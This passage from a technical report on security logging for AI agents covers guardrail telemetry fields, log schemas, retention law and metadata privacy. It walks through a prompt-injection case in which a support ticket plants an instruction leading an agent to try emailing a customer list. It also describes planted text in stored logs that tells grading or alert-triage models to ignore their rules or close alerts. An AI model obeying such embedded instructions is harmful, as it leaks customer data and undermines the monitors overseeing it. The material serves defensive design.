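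The record needs one field for the rule's result and another for its enforcement mode, as in d-3. Microsoft's fields partly meet this need, because each finding can have its own policy decision alongside the decision for the whole span. A finding of "deny" inside a span marked "allow" shows that the harness did not apply the rule's result. It doesn't show whether the rule was being tested without enforcement or was overridden by another policy, so a separate field for the mode is still needed.

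### Names that vendors already use

Vendors have added their own fields ahead of a standard. NVIDIA says its guardrail software sets `rail.stop` to true when it blocks a request. The monitoring company Dynatrace added `gen_ai.guardrail.id` and `gen_ai.guardrail.version` in its *Semantic Dictionary changelog version 1.321* (2025). Splunk's *Instrument your AI agent with OpenTelemetry Cisco AI Defense* describes a library that can attach `gen_ai.security.event_id`, which identifies an event in Cisco's security product.

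OpenTelemetry's list includes none of these three `gen_ai` attributes. Because a field can have the `gen_ai` prefix without being standard, the company should check that each field is on the list before building an alert on it.

Many policies refuse any call that no rule explicitly allows, so there is no matching rule to log. The other schemes handle this case poorly, but Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, recommends writing a span for the refusal anyway, with the rule name `default-deny` and a flag showing that the rule is implicit. It also recommends linking retries through a common trace identifier, which the spans of s-41 already share.

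### OCSF and the OWASP standard

A company's security team often works in a different system from its developers and may never open a trace. OCSF is an open-source project for security teams. According to its description, it gives vendors a common schema for security events and lets them extend it. An analyst can use it to compare a login record from one product with a file-access record from another.

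OCSF version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a profile for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. A profile is a set of attributes that can be added to existing kinds of event. In lmodel's *Class* pages, a third-party rendering of the schema, this profile applies to API, datastore and process activity and has two attributes. One describes the model. The other is the message context, which in lmodel's rendering holds the AI's role, the application and service involved, token counts and a conversation identifier.

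Tenzir's documentation lists the possible roles, including user, assistant, tool, agent, orchestrator and retriever. These describe a participant's function, so they can't replace a trust label. For example, ticket c-7 and the company's own customer records both came from tools. In the OpenClaw tests by Zhao and colleagues, a stranger in a group chat had the role "user".

In a VentureBeat guest post, Nikhil Mungel suggests that the token counts could help, because a sudden rise might reveal an unusually large hidden prompt. That would not catch c-7, because the whole ticket is only about 575 tokens and ordinary tickets could easily vary in length by more than that.

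The wider OCSF schema has general objects for policies and rules, but its AI profile does not connect them to what a model has read. AWS reports that the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have begun working together to align security and operational records more closely. A shared trust label would be a good thing for them to work on.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has its own standard for agents, the Agent Observability Standard (AOS). It names the steps an agent takes and maps them to both formats. *AOS tracing with Open Telemetry* has separate steps for a tool request, its result, a memory lookup and a document search. Another step covers events that trigger an agent without a user's request, which would suit an agent that answers incoming email. A shared execution identifier links each tool request to its result.

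The standard calls for logging the exact inputs and outputs of every model call and tool call, although it allows sensitive data to be hashed, shortened or redacted. It also calls for logging the agent's reasoning, which in s-41 could be a false explanation supplied by the attacker.

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* records a tool call as ordinary API activity. It puts the tool's arguments, the session and the reasoning under `unmapped`, OCSF's place for data with no standard field. A security product can store this data, but a search that uses only standard fields will not find it. The standard also lets the operator attach policy checks, and OWASP's example attaches them to tool requests and messages. Neither mapping shows a field for the check's decision.

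### Where the gaps are

The company can still use a shared format for everything it covers and add attributes of its own for the rest. For t-3, it could write a guardrail span with Microsoft's fields, a span link to the reading of c-7, and these additions:

```
company.input.trust_label    untrusted
company.input.items          c-7, output of t-2
company.policy.mode          enforced
```

Starting custom field names with the company's own prefix prevents confusion with later standard names. Storing a trust label now lets the company translate its old records if OpenTelemetry later adopts one.

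In the table, "guardrail fields" means Microsoft's version of the draft span, and the OCSF column covers only the AI profile.

| What the log needs | OpenTelemetry, published | Guardrail fields | Threat detection proposal | OCSF | OWASP mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content enters** | | | | | |
| Call that brought it in | Tool call identifier | Target identifier or parent span | Span it is attached to | No | Execution identifier |
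| Possible authors | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trust label | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fingerprint | No | Input hash | No | No | Hashing optional |
| **Detector looks** | | | | | |
| Score | Evaluation field, made for another purpose | Yes | No | No | No |
| Detector version | No | Yes | Version of the rules only | No | No |
| Threshold | No | Only as free metadata | No | No | No |
| **Tool call decided** | | | | | |
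| Outcome | No | Five values | Four values | No | No |
| Rule or policy, with version | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcement mode | No | No | No; a trial is logged as `allow` | No | No |
| **Link from content to decision** | No | Only if the developer adds a span link | No dedicated field | No | No |

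## Why not keep every prompt and response?

The records of s-41 include ticket c-7's source, its labels, a keyed hash and a detector's score, but not its text. The company could also store the text of every prompt, response, tool argument and tool result, which is called raw capture. This would let an investigator read the hidden instruction, but the company would then have to protect a growing collection of customers' messages and its own secrets.

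### What the text can show

Nobody knows before an incident which details will matter, so no log has a field for all of them. For example, the instruction in c-7 might use the internal code name of a customer export, which would suggest that its author worked at the company or had already broken in.

Stored text also lets a company run a better detector on old content. In the earlier example, a company's agents read a million items a day, ten of them attacks, and its detector catches 90%. It misses one attack a day, or 90 in 90 days. A new detector that caught half of those would reveal 45 old attacks, but only if the company still had the text. Old scores wouldn't help, since they came from the detector that missed the attacks. If the new detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, rescanning all 90 million items would raise about 900,000 false alerts. Rescanning only the 2% that preceded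 a sensitive tool call would cut that to about 18,000.

Log schemas become outdated in the same way. If the company decides next year to record whether a ticket contains text that a human reader can't see, it will need the original HTML of old tickets to fill in the new field, because the plain text that the model read won't be enough.

A hash can't fill these gaps. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide from a small security lab, recommends hashing the complete input just before each model call and storing a full copy elsewhere. The hash establishes which input the model received, but an investigator needs the copy to understand it. If the attacker deletes c-7 after the attack and the company has no other copy, investigators have no text to match against the hash `9f2c…`. If storage is limited, Darinor would still keep search results and memory entries,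 because they differ between runs and disappear afterwards.

The model provider may have a copy, but not for long. Darinor reports that OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers with a zero-retention agreement. An investigator who learns of the attack in the sixth week would no longer find a copy there.

Keeping the text can also protect people. Surapani and colleagues argue that a person should be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. In s-52, the employee who approved one price list could be blamed for a leaked customer list. The poisoned ticket would be strong evidence in the employee's defence, and an outsider could assess it more easily than the company's own label of "untrusted".

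### Secrets and personal data in a second place

In s-41, the policy blocked the agent from emailing the customer list, so the list stayed inside the company. But `search_crm` had already returned the list to the agent, and raw capture would have copied it into the log. The customer database may limit each employee to certain records, while any engineer who has to fix a fault can often open the monitoring system. The log could therefore expose the list to people who had no access to the original.

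Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal data in the prompts and outputs of Datadog's own agents. They also note that an agent may have to pass a credential to an authorised tool. A log of complete tool arguments would store that credential, and anyone who could read the log could use it.

Capturing complete prompts also multiplies the copies. Unless the harness compacts the conversation, each model query repeats everything before it. If every step adds L characters, a log of n complete prompts contains

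L(1 + 2 + … + n) = L · n(n + 1)/2 characters.

If each step adds 2,000 characters to the prompt, then after 100 queries the final prompt has 200,000 characters and the log has 10.1 million, about 50 times as many. A ticket that entered the prompt before the second query would appear in 99 prompts. If its author later asked the company to erase it, the company would have to find all 99 copies.

Storage cost is a weaker objection, because the harness can save a lot of space by storing each distinct text once and referring to it afterwards. System prompts, the operator's standing instructions, often stay the same from one request to the next, and they made up 69% of input tokens in the traces behind a 2026 Datadog report that Levine and colleagues cite. Storing each text once doesn't make it less sensitive, though.

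### The DeepSeek exposure

In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a log database open to the internet without a password. Wiz's researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing subdomains, then found two unusual open ports that led to the database. One table, `log_stream`, held more than a million entries going back to 6 January, including chat histories and API keys in plain text. Fortune (2025) reported that the search took only minutes.

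The table held ordinary telemetry, with columns for the time, the span name and the service that wrote each entry. The chats and keys were in a column of logged strings. If DeepSeek had not logged that text, the leak would still have revealed how its services were connected, but not what its users had written.

DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. It is unclear from Wiz's account whether anyone else had found it first. Any visitor would have had full control over the database's contents, and so could have changed the data as well as read it.

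Each additional place that captures text gives attackers another target. Darinor suggests using a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the model provider, as a second capture point. Levine and colleagues describe how attackers published two malicious versions of one such program, LiteLLM, in March 2026. A compromised gateway can expose the prompts passing through it even if it stores nothing, but if it has kept past prompts, the attacker may also get months of old text.

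### Stored text in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and ChatGPT's conversation logs have become a large part of the dispute.

In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the company still had to preserve data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

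OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes the original order as covering API content as well as ChatGPT content. A business that built an agent on OpenAI's API could therefore have deleted its own logs while OpenAI had to keep a copy of the same prompts.

The plaintiffs then sought the conversations themselves, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards for users: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data. The order covered even logs with no direct connection to the plaintiffs' articles, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. In March, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times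 Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported an order for 88 million output logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

Producing such records takes work. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expected to need about twelve weeks to prepare 20 million logs and 36 weeks for the 120 million the plaintiffs had wanted. Staff had to retrieve the data from an offline system and process it manually. OpenAI also argued that keeping logs for longer would increase the risk of a breach.

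Deleting text can also cause legal trouble. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also allege that OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use, and that it redacted the 20 million so heavily that the court called them unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI rejects the accusations (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*).

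This case was a copyright dispute over a product's conversation history, but a customer whose data leaked through a support agent could ask for the agent's prompts on the same principle. Those prompts might help the company by showing that a stranger planted the instruction that caused the leak, but they might also show that the agent had been mishandling other customers' records for months. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris, treats the orders as relevant to any company that develops or uses AI. A company that sets a deletion schedule before any dispute, and can suspend it when one begins, is in a better position than one that starts deleting afterwards.

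### Instructions planted in the log

If the log contains the text of c-7, it also contains the attacker's instruction, which other models may read. Datadog uses language models to grade stored conversations. Levine and colleagues point out that such a conversation could include an instruction for the grader to ignore its scoring rules and approve an unsafe response. They describe this as a risk and don't report a successful attack. The grader in their example can't call tools, so the instruction could change the score it gives but couldn't make it take other actions.

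Misleading a model that triages security alerts would be more dangerous. If the company let such a model close alerts it considered false, the attacker who wrote c-7 could add a line claiming that the ticket was part of an approved security test. The attacker could then try to mislead both the support agent and the system meant to catch that attack. The company can reduce this risk by giving the triage model only fixed-value fields, or by requiring a person to confirm before the model closes an alert based on stored text.

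Stored attacks can also create new alerts. A detector that scans the grader's input may flag the instruction in c-7 again, so the company would count one attack twice. Levine and colleagues evaluate their graders separately from their chat agents, partly to avoid unnecessary alerts.

Conventional logging software has had a similar weakness. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging library Log4j. Log4j interpreted certain expressions inside the messages it recorded, so an attacker who got such an expression into a log could make the server fetch and run the attacker's code.

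### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require them to keep all text. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to at least one of three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
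- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

The article doesn't mention prompts or responses. It requires logging of input data only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and only when the input led to a match. The log must also include the times of each use, the reference database and the people who verified the result. Because the lawmakers named input data only in this case, the rest of the article probably doesn't create a general duty to store it.

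Two other articles set the minimum retention period. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop high-risk systems, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law, so a privacy rule can still require earlier deletion.

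These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2027 for systems under the product safety laws in its Annex I. The timetable is now:

| System | Logging duties |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | From 2 December 2027 |
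| High-risk systems under the product safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The company's support agent is probably not high-risk, because answering customers' tickets isn't one of the listed uses. That could change if the company used it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

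The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the agent if it works for the company in the EU and handles the personal data of people there. Two of its principles limit the logging of raw prompts and responses. Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), restricts personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), restricts how long the company may keep that data in a form that identifies people.

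Neither principle bans text from security logs. The GDPR's Recital 49 recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, so far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The company would have to explain why it needs the text of a ticket, who may read it and when it will delete it. Keeping text from suspicious sessions for a month is much easier to justify than keeping every conversation indefinitely in case it proves useful.

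Compliance guides disagree about how much detail Article 12 requires. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and connects the first of the three purposes with identifying inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. Flux Point Studios, a vendor, takes the narrow view that logs should contain what the three purposes need, with pseudonyms in place of direct identifiers. Agent Liability EU takes the wider view that the log must be enough to reconstruct what the system did at the time of an alleged failure. It presents after-the-fact verification of compliance as part of Article 12, but the article contains no such wording.

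The narrow reading fits the text better, although it leaves unclear how much the first purpose requires. Even under the wide reading, an event log could show what the support agent did in s-41 without including the ticket that prompted it. The European Commission's planned guidelines will cover Articles 12 and 26 and may settle the question.

If a company writes complete prompts into a high-risk system's automatic log, the six-month minimum may apply to those prompts too, unless data protection law requires earlier deletion. Storing the text separately makes a shorter retention period easier to justify. The 2026 regulation also allows the EU's AI Office to order operators under its supervision to retain data it considers necessary for checking compliance, so they may have to keep some data past the planned deletion date.

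### Where supporters and critics disagree

Supporters and critics of storing full prompts and responses can agree that a hash is unreadable and that logs sometimes leak. They disagree about how often investigators need the text and how reliably a company can restrict access to it. Some invented figures show how much the decision to store the text depends on those two estimates.

Suppose a company investigates ten agent incidents a year, and having the text saves $50,000 whenever it proves decisive. Let p be the share of incidents in which that happens, and q the yearly chance of a leak that would cost $5 million. Ignoring running costs, a year's worth of text is worth keeping if

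10 × p × $50,000 > q × $5,000,000, or p > 10q.

The text must be decisive in more than 10% of incidents if q is 1%, and in more than half if q is 5%. Two competent security teams could therefore agree on all the harms and still reach opposite decisions.

Whether to log the full text depends partly on where it came from. If c-7 is still in the ticket system, an investigator can open it and check it against the hash. But a web page may have changed since the agent read it, and a tool result may never have existed anywhere else. Saving the full text is far more useful for those sources than for records the company already keeps, so saving it for all content would store a lot of text for little benefit.

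Keeping text for 30 days instead of a year would cut the cost of a leak by a factor of about twelve, if the cost is proportional to the amount of text. With a q of 5%, the text would then have to be decisive in only about 4% of incidents. But the company could count only incidents it discovered within those 30 days. If a poisoned memory lay unused for three months, the text that explained it would be deleted before the agent used the memory. This trade-off is the main reason to consider a separate, restricted and short-lived content store.

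Supporters can fairly reply to the DeepSeek case that a competent company would have set a password, and that a company could protect its logs the same way it already protects its customer database. Critics can reply that access restrictions fail through ordinary mistakes, and that more people tend to read the logs once engineers find them useful for debugging. We can't tell from the DeepSeek case alone how common such mistakes are, because log stores that stay secure go unreported.

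Access controls don't protect text from a court order, because the company can still read it and a judge can require it to. Deleting text sooner protects it better, but a court can order the company to stop deleting. In May 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

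## How is an event kept to bounded metadata, and what does it still reveal?

The records of s-41 describe ticket c-7 without copying it, so a leak or a court order would expose much less than if the company stored the text. Bounded metadata consists of fields whose possible values or lengths are fixed in advance, such as categories, counts, identifiers and hashes. A category from a short list reveals very little about a text, but an identifier or a hash can reveal a lot to someone who has other records to compare it with.

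### How much one event can hold

A field with a fixed list of values can hold only so many bits of information. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so a field with eight permitted values holds at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. If an event E has k fields, and field i has nᵢ permitted values, then the information that E reveals about a text T is at most

I(T; E) ≤ log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ nₖ bits.

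For an event about the reading of c-7, the fields might be these:

| Field | Permitted values | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of source | 16 | 4.0 |
| Trust label | 4 | 2.0 |
| Size band | 8 | 3.0 |
| Scan status | 5 | 2.3 |
| Score band | 10 | 3.3 |
| Outcome | 3 | 1.6 |
| **Total** | 76,800 combinations | **16.2** |

That is about as much as two characters of stored text. The ticket's 2,300 characters take up 18,400 bits at eight bits each. Because English is predictable, common estimates put its information content at about one bit per character. Even at that rate, the ticket holds 2,300 bits, about 140 times the event's maximum, so nobody could reconstruct the hidden instruction from these six fields.

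The bound limits how much information an event holds, but not how sensitive that information is. A yes-or-no field for "mentions a medical condition" holds one bit, and that bit could be the most private fact in the ticket. Categories are safer when they describe where a text came from and what the harness did with it, rather than what the text was about.

This calculation doesn't cover identifiers and hashes. The identifier "c-7" contains none of the ticket's words, but anyone who can also open the ticket system can use it to fetch all 2,300 characters. Someone could also match a timestamp to an entry in the mail service's log. A year has about 31.5 billion milliseconds, so a time exact to the millisecond holds about 35 bits, more than twice as much as the six fields together. What such fields reveal depends on the reader's other records, so the company can't work out a limit from the event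 alone.

The maximum also grows with each event, so a thousand events of this kind could hold 16,200 bits. About 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number, so in principle three linked events could single out one person. Real events hold less than the maximum because some values are far more common than others.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured the effect of linking records. They invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each and had an agent do one travel, one health, one shopping and one career task for each user. Four language models then tried to infer the attributes from the agent's tool calls, without seeing the conversations. They were right 17.97% of the time when guessing without any calls, 26.25% with the calls from one task, and 32.77% with the calls from all four.

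Those traces included tool arguments and results, which bounded events leave out. Adding arguments raised the success rate by 13.18 percentage points over tool metadata and call order alone, and adding results raised it by 10.01. Leaving both out should therefore remove most of this risk. To make the remaining metadata harder to link, the company could give each user a new pseudonym every month and keep the list of real names elsewhere.

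### Designing the fields

The harness can write everything and let a filter remove the sensitive parts, or it can write only the fields on a permitted list. Filtering works only if someone has anticipated every place where sensitive text can appear. Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code's prompt event has held the same text in two attributes, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, when prompt logging is on. A company whose filter deleted only `prompt` would have started storing prompts when it upgraded, and Anthropic tells operators to name both attributes in their filters. A permitted list would have dropped the new attribute automatically.

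For a field with fixed categories, ordinary code should map each raw value to one on the list and use "other" for anything it doesn't recognise. The company should also count how often "other" appears, since a sudden rise suggests that the list is out of date. Published lists may still allow custom values. OpenTelemetry, for example, defines standard values for operation names and error types but lets a library write its own when none of them applies, so the company has to restrict those fields to a fixed list itself.

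An event can record a text's size as a band instead of an exact count. With eight bands, each with an upper limit four times the previous one, the first would cover texts of up to 64 characters, the second 65 to 256, the third 257 to 1,024, and so on. Ticket c-7, at 2,300 characters, would fall in the band from 1,025 to 4,096. Only a handful of tickets might have exactly 2,300 characters, so recording the exact count would help someone identify the ticket. Investigators lose little with bands, because the fingerprint already shows whether two texts are identical.

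Length caps are much better at limiting storage than at keeping secrets out of the log. When an operator turns on tool details, Claude Code truncates each argument in its `tool_input` field at 512 characters and the whole field at about 4,000. A 512-character argument can still hold a password or ten 50-character lines of a customer list. Claude Code's default limit for longer content is 60 KB, about 26 times the size of c-7.

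The software that receives events should accept only the fields defined in its schema. Otherwise, a developer who adds a `ticket_preview` field while fixing a fault could fill the log with customers' messages. Rejecting the entire event keeps that text out but also loses the security record. If an outside tool server could cause an undefined field to appear, an attacker could use this to keep events out of the log. The receiver could instead drop the undefined field, keep the rest of the event and record that it dropped a field.

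### How text gets back in

Even a short event can have fields that look like metadata but contain someone's words:

| Field | How text gets in | What to record instead |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | The mail service replies "no mailbox for anna.k" | An error class, such as "unknown recipient" |
| URL | The agent opens `/orders?customer=anna.k` | An identifier for an approved site, or "other" |
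| File path | The agent reads `/anna/divorce/letter.docx` | A folder category and a file type |
| Reason | A reviewer types "customer is in hospital" | A reason code |
| Tool name | An outside server puts an instruction in the name | The company's own identifier for the tool |

Error messages are easy to miss because developers write them for debugging. In Claude Code, the login event records only an error category, and the internal-error event records only the error's class and sometimes a system code. But `api_error`, which records a failed request to the model, includes an error message by default. If a service quotes part of the rejected request in its reply, that field could contain a user's text.

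When Claude Code records which code repository a session used, it removes any credentials, query string and fragment from the address. Stripping these parts removes the customer's name in the table, but it leaves the path. An attacker who tricks an agent into opening a web page can put stolen data in the path as easily as in the query string, and the log would then hold a copy of that data unless it recorded a site identifier instead of the address.

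A third-party tool's name and description can bring untrusted text into the log even when content capture is off. OpenTelemetry makes tool arguments and results opt-in, but recommends recording the tool's name and, if available, its description. The owner of the third-party server writes both, so their text can also reach any model that reads the log.

Claude Code's `mcp_tool` placeholder keeps the names of outside tools out of the log, but an investigator then can't tell those tools apart. The company could give each tool a number when an employee approves it, log "tool 17", and keep the name and description in a separate table.

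### OpenAI's change to Codex

A single line of code can send the same text to two groups of readers, as happened in Codex until OpenAI changed its tracing in March 2026.

Codex has separate settings for where it sends logs, traces and metrics. Inside OpenAI, the logs go to IT and security staff, while the traces are meant to show engineers why Codex runs slowly on colleagues' machines. But owenlin0 (2026) explains in *feat(otel): safe tracing* that the code wrote both through one command in the Rust library `tracing`. The library doesn't firmly separate log entries from trace events, and the software attached to it has to choose what to collect. Codex's trace exporter was in effect attached to the whole stream, log entries included.

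To record the event for a user's prompt, Codex joined the pieces of the message, checked whether prompt logging was on, and wrote either the text or a redaction placeholder. If OpenAI turned prompt logging on for its security staff, the prompt could also go to the engineers' traces, because nothing controlled where the text went.

The change, which OpenAI merged on 6 March, gave developers separate commands for logs and traces, plus a third that writes to both with different fields for each. It removed the following from exported traces:

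- the text of users' prompts
- tool arguments and tool output
- the names and origins of MCP servers
- users' email addresses and account identifiers
- the name of the computer
- general tool-decision events
- general events about streamed responses
- a complete debugging copy of each tool call.

Traces still contain durations, counts, lengths, statuses, token counts, a summary of where each tool came from, and standardised error classes. These are enough to find a slow step.

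OpenAI kept the rest in its security logs, which the pull request describes as intentionally rich in content because tool calls, arguments, outputs and sometimes users' own text are useful there. The change therefore limited which staff receive the content, but left the security logs as sensitive as before. The change also removed tool decisions from the traces along with the text, so a company that uses Codex and exports only traces will have no `codex.tool_decision` events.

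The new arrangement still depends on developers choosing the right command and putting only safe fields in it. owenlin0 describes a filter that selects records by kind, so a prompt placed in a trace event by mistake could still be exported. A permitted-field list at the exporter would catch that. A later change by starr-openai (2026) applies the same division to Codex's servers, keeping some raw identifiers out of exported spans but leaving them in local debugging events.

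### Comparing the defaults

Four systems take different approaches to content:

| | Default | Ways to add content | Free text that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Export off; prompts, responses and arguments redacted | Several separate switches | API error messages |
| Codex | Export off; prompts redacted | A switch for prompts | Tool arguments and output in logs |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | No prompts, responses or tool content | Opt-in fields, or an external store | Tool names and descriptions |
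| Director Safety Telemetry | Content forbidden | None | Explanations and attributes |

Turning on export has different consequences in Claude Code and Codex. OpenAI documents a setting that redacts users' prompts by default, but this offers little protection if the same text appears in a tool's arguments.

Claude Code's main switches are:

| Switch | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompt text |
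| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Response text |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Arguments, commands, and the real names of tools and servers |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output and web results, in traces |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Complete requests and responses |

A security team can turn on tool details and leave prompts off. But if the response switch isn't set, the prompt switch also controls responses, so a company that wants only prompts has to turn responses off explicitly. The last switch adds the whole conversation history, which includes what the others would reveal. Claude Code ignores that switch in a project's own settings, so a downloaded repository can't turn on full capture.

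Claude Code's optional report of company-wide settings is closer to an allowlist. It exports only setting names that its schema declares. It keeps true-or-false values, most numbers, and strings with fixed options, and redacts nearly all other strings. But it leaves the user-chosen names of environment variables unchanged. A variable called `ACME_MERGER_KEY` would reveal a secret even with its value removed.

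The strictest of the four is *Director Safety Telemetry v1*, a schema from Anulum, which publishes the Director-AI safety software. An event has fields for the component that made a decision, the decision, a threshold, a score and the delay. Evidence appears only as references, and receiving software must reject any unknown top-level field. In the sample event, a component stopped a response because its score of 0.31 was below the threshold of 0.5.

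Anulum's *Safety Event Schema* also fixes the list of decisions and the list of places where a component can run. It limits scores to between 0 and 1 but doesn't limit their precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number can take almost 2⁶² values in that range, enough to encode seven characters of text. Rounding to two decimal places leaves 101 values, or 6.7 bits.

The schema also has a required explanation and extra attributes, both of which accept strings. If a developer added an attribute called `ticket_title`, the event would pass the check on top-level fields. Anulum asks receivers to reject attributes with unsafe names or values, but this has the same weakness as filtering, because receivers must recognise unsafe text. A company adopting the schema could close this gap by allowing only listed attributes and a fixed set of explanations.

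### Why hashes need a key

A hash protects a long, unfamiliar text far better than a short one. To recover a phone number from an ordinary hash, someone can hash every possible number and look for a match. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so trying them all takes ten seconds at a billion hashes a second. Email addresses are even easier to recover if the attacker has a list of real ones.

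Nobody could guess all 2,300 characters of c-7 this way, but many messages come from templates. A reader who knows the whole message except a six-digit customer number needs at most a million guesses, which take a thousandth of a second. Anthropic says it made Claude Code's policy digest optional because someone could similarly recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

Adding a random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing doesn't solve the problem. If the log stores the salt beside the hash, the attacker can add it to every guess. And if each event has a new salt, the same ticket gets a different hash each time, so the company can no longer find the other sessions that read it.

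A keyed hash avoids both problems as long as the key stays secret. Someone who steals only the log can't test guesses, and the company can still match identical texts. Anyone with the key can still recover the phone number in ten seconds, so the people who read the log should not have the key.

An attacker who takes over the harness could steal the key for these hashes if it were stored there, so the company could instead keep the key in a separate service that accepts text and returns a hash. If that service answered at most 1,000 requests a second, an attacker would need about 116 days to try ten billion phone numbers, and the service's records would show the attempt.

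A reader without the key can still see which hashes repeat. If one recipient's hash appears in a third of all decision records, it probably belongs to the company's largest customer. A reader who can also use the agent can test a guess. An employee who suspects that `e05a…` in record d-3 is a particular journalist's address can ask the agent to email that journalist, then check whether the new decision record contains the same hash. This takes one request per guess, so it works for a short list of candidates but not for ten billion phone numbers.

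Separate keys for recipients and content prevent hashes from matching across those fields. Changing a key every month also prevents matches across months, and once the company destroys an old key, nobody can test guesses against the hashes made with it. But changing keys makes investigations harder. If one agent read c-7 in March and another read it in May, the two events would have different hashes, and the company would have to connect them by the ticket's identifier.

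### What sizes and timings reveal

Events without any text still contain sizes and times. Studies of encrypted network traffic give some idea of what these can reveal, because an eavesdropper sees the size and time of each packet but can't read its contents.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect one topic, the legality of money laundering, from the traffic of 28 language models as they streamed their answers. They sent each model 100 versions of the question, repeatedly, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a combined measure of precision and recall, where random guessing would score about 50%. They also estimated that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic, an attacker could still find 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without a false alarm. That estimate extrapolates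 from a test in which the topic was much more common, so an attacker could do worse on real traffic.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added defences after McDonald and Bar Or told them about the attack. Padding, batching and decoy packets each lowered the classifier's score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the main tests, which used a model that was unusually hard to protect.

Most of this doesn't carry over to an ordinary log, because the attack uses a long sequence of packet sizes and times, and a log usually has one total size and one duration for each response. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the sequence helps in identifying which of ten models produced a response, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Features describing the sizes of successive bursts of packets gave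 86.9% accuracy, while total response volume gave 23.1%.

A log of the time and size of every streamed fragment would be much closer to a packet capture. The company should avoid keeping such records unless it needs them to fix a fault.

Some findings apply more directly because they use numbers that logs do hold:

| Information used | What it revealed | Accuracy | Guessing | Similar data in a log |
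|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request traffic, mainly its size | Which of six kinds of prompt | 51.7% | 16.7% | Prompt length |
| Total response volume | Which of six kinds of prompt | 37.1% | 16.7% | Response length |
| Workflow timing, without sizes | Which of ten kinds of multi-agent task | 54.0% to 58.7% | 10% | Start and end times of spans |

These figures come from Pouryousef and colleagues. Prompt length worked well because requests to summarise a text include that text. The median summary request was 1,388 bytes, compared with 77.5 bytes for a maths question. Size bands would hide much of this variation. With the eight bands described earlier, the medians for maths, logic, code and adversarial requests all fall between 65 and 256 bytes, so only the medians for summaries and technical explanations would stand out.

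The timing result applies less exactly to traces, because some of its features describe individual packets. But a trace still records when each model query and tool call began and ended, which preserves much of the work's timing pattern. It usually also names the tools, and those names probably reveal more about the task than the timing does. Timing becomes important if the company removes the names and assumes the trace is then anonymous.

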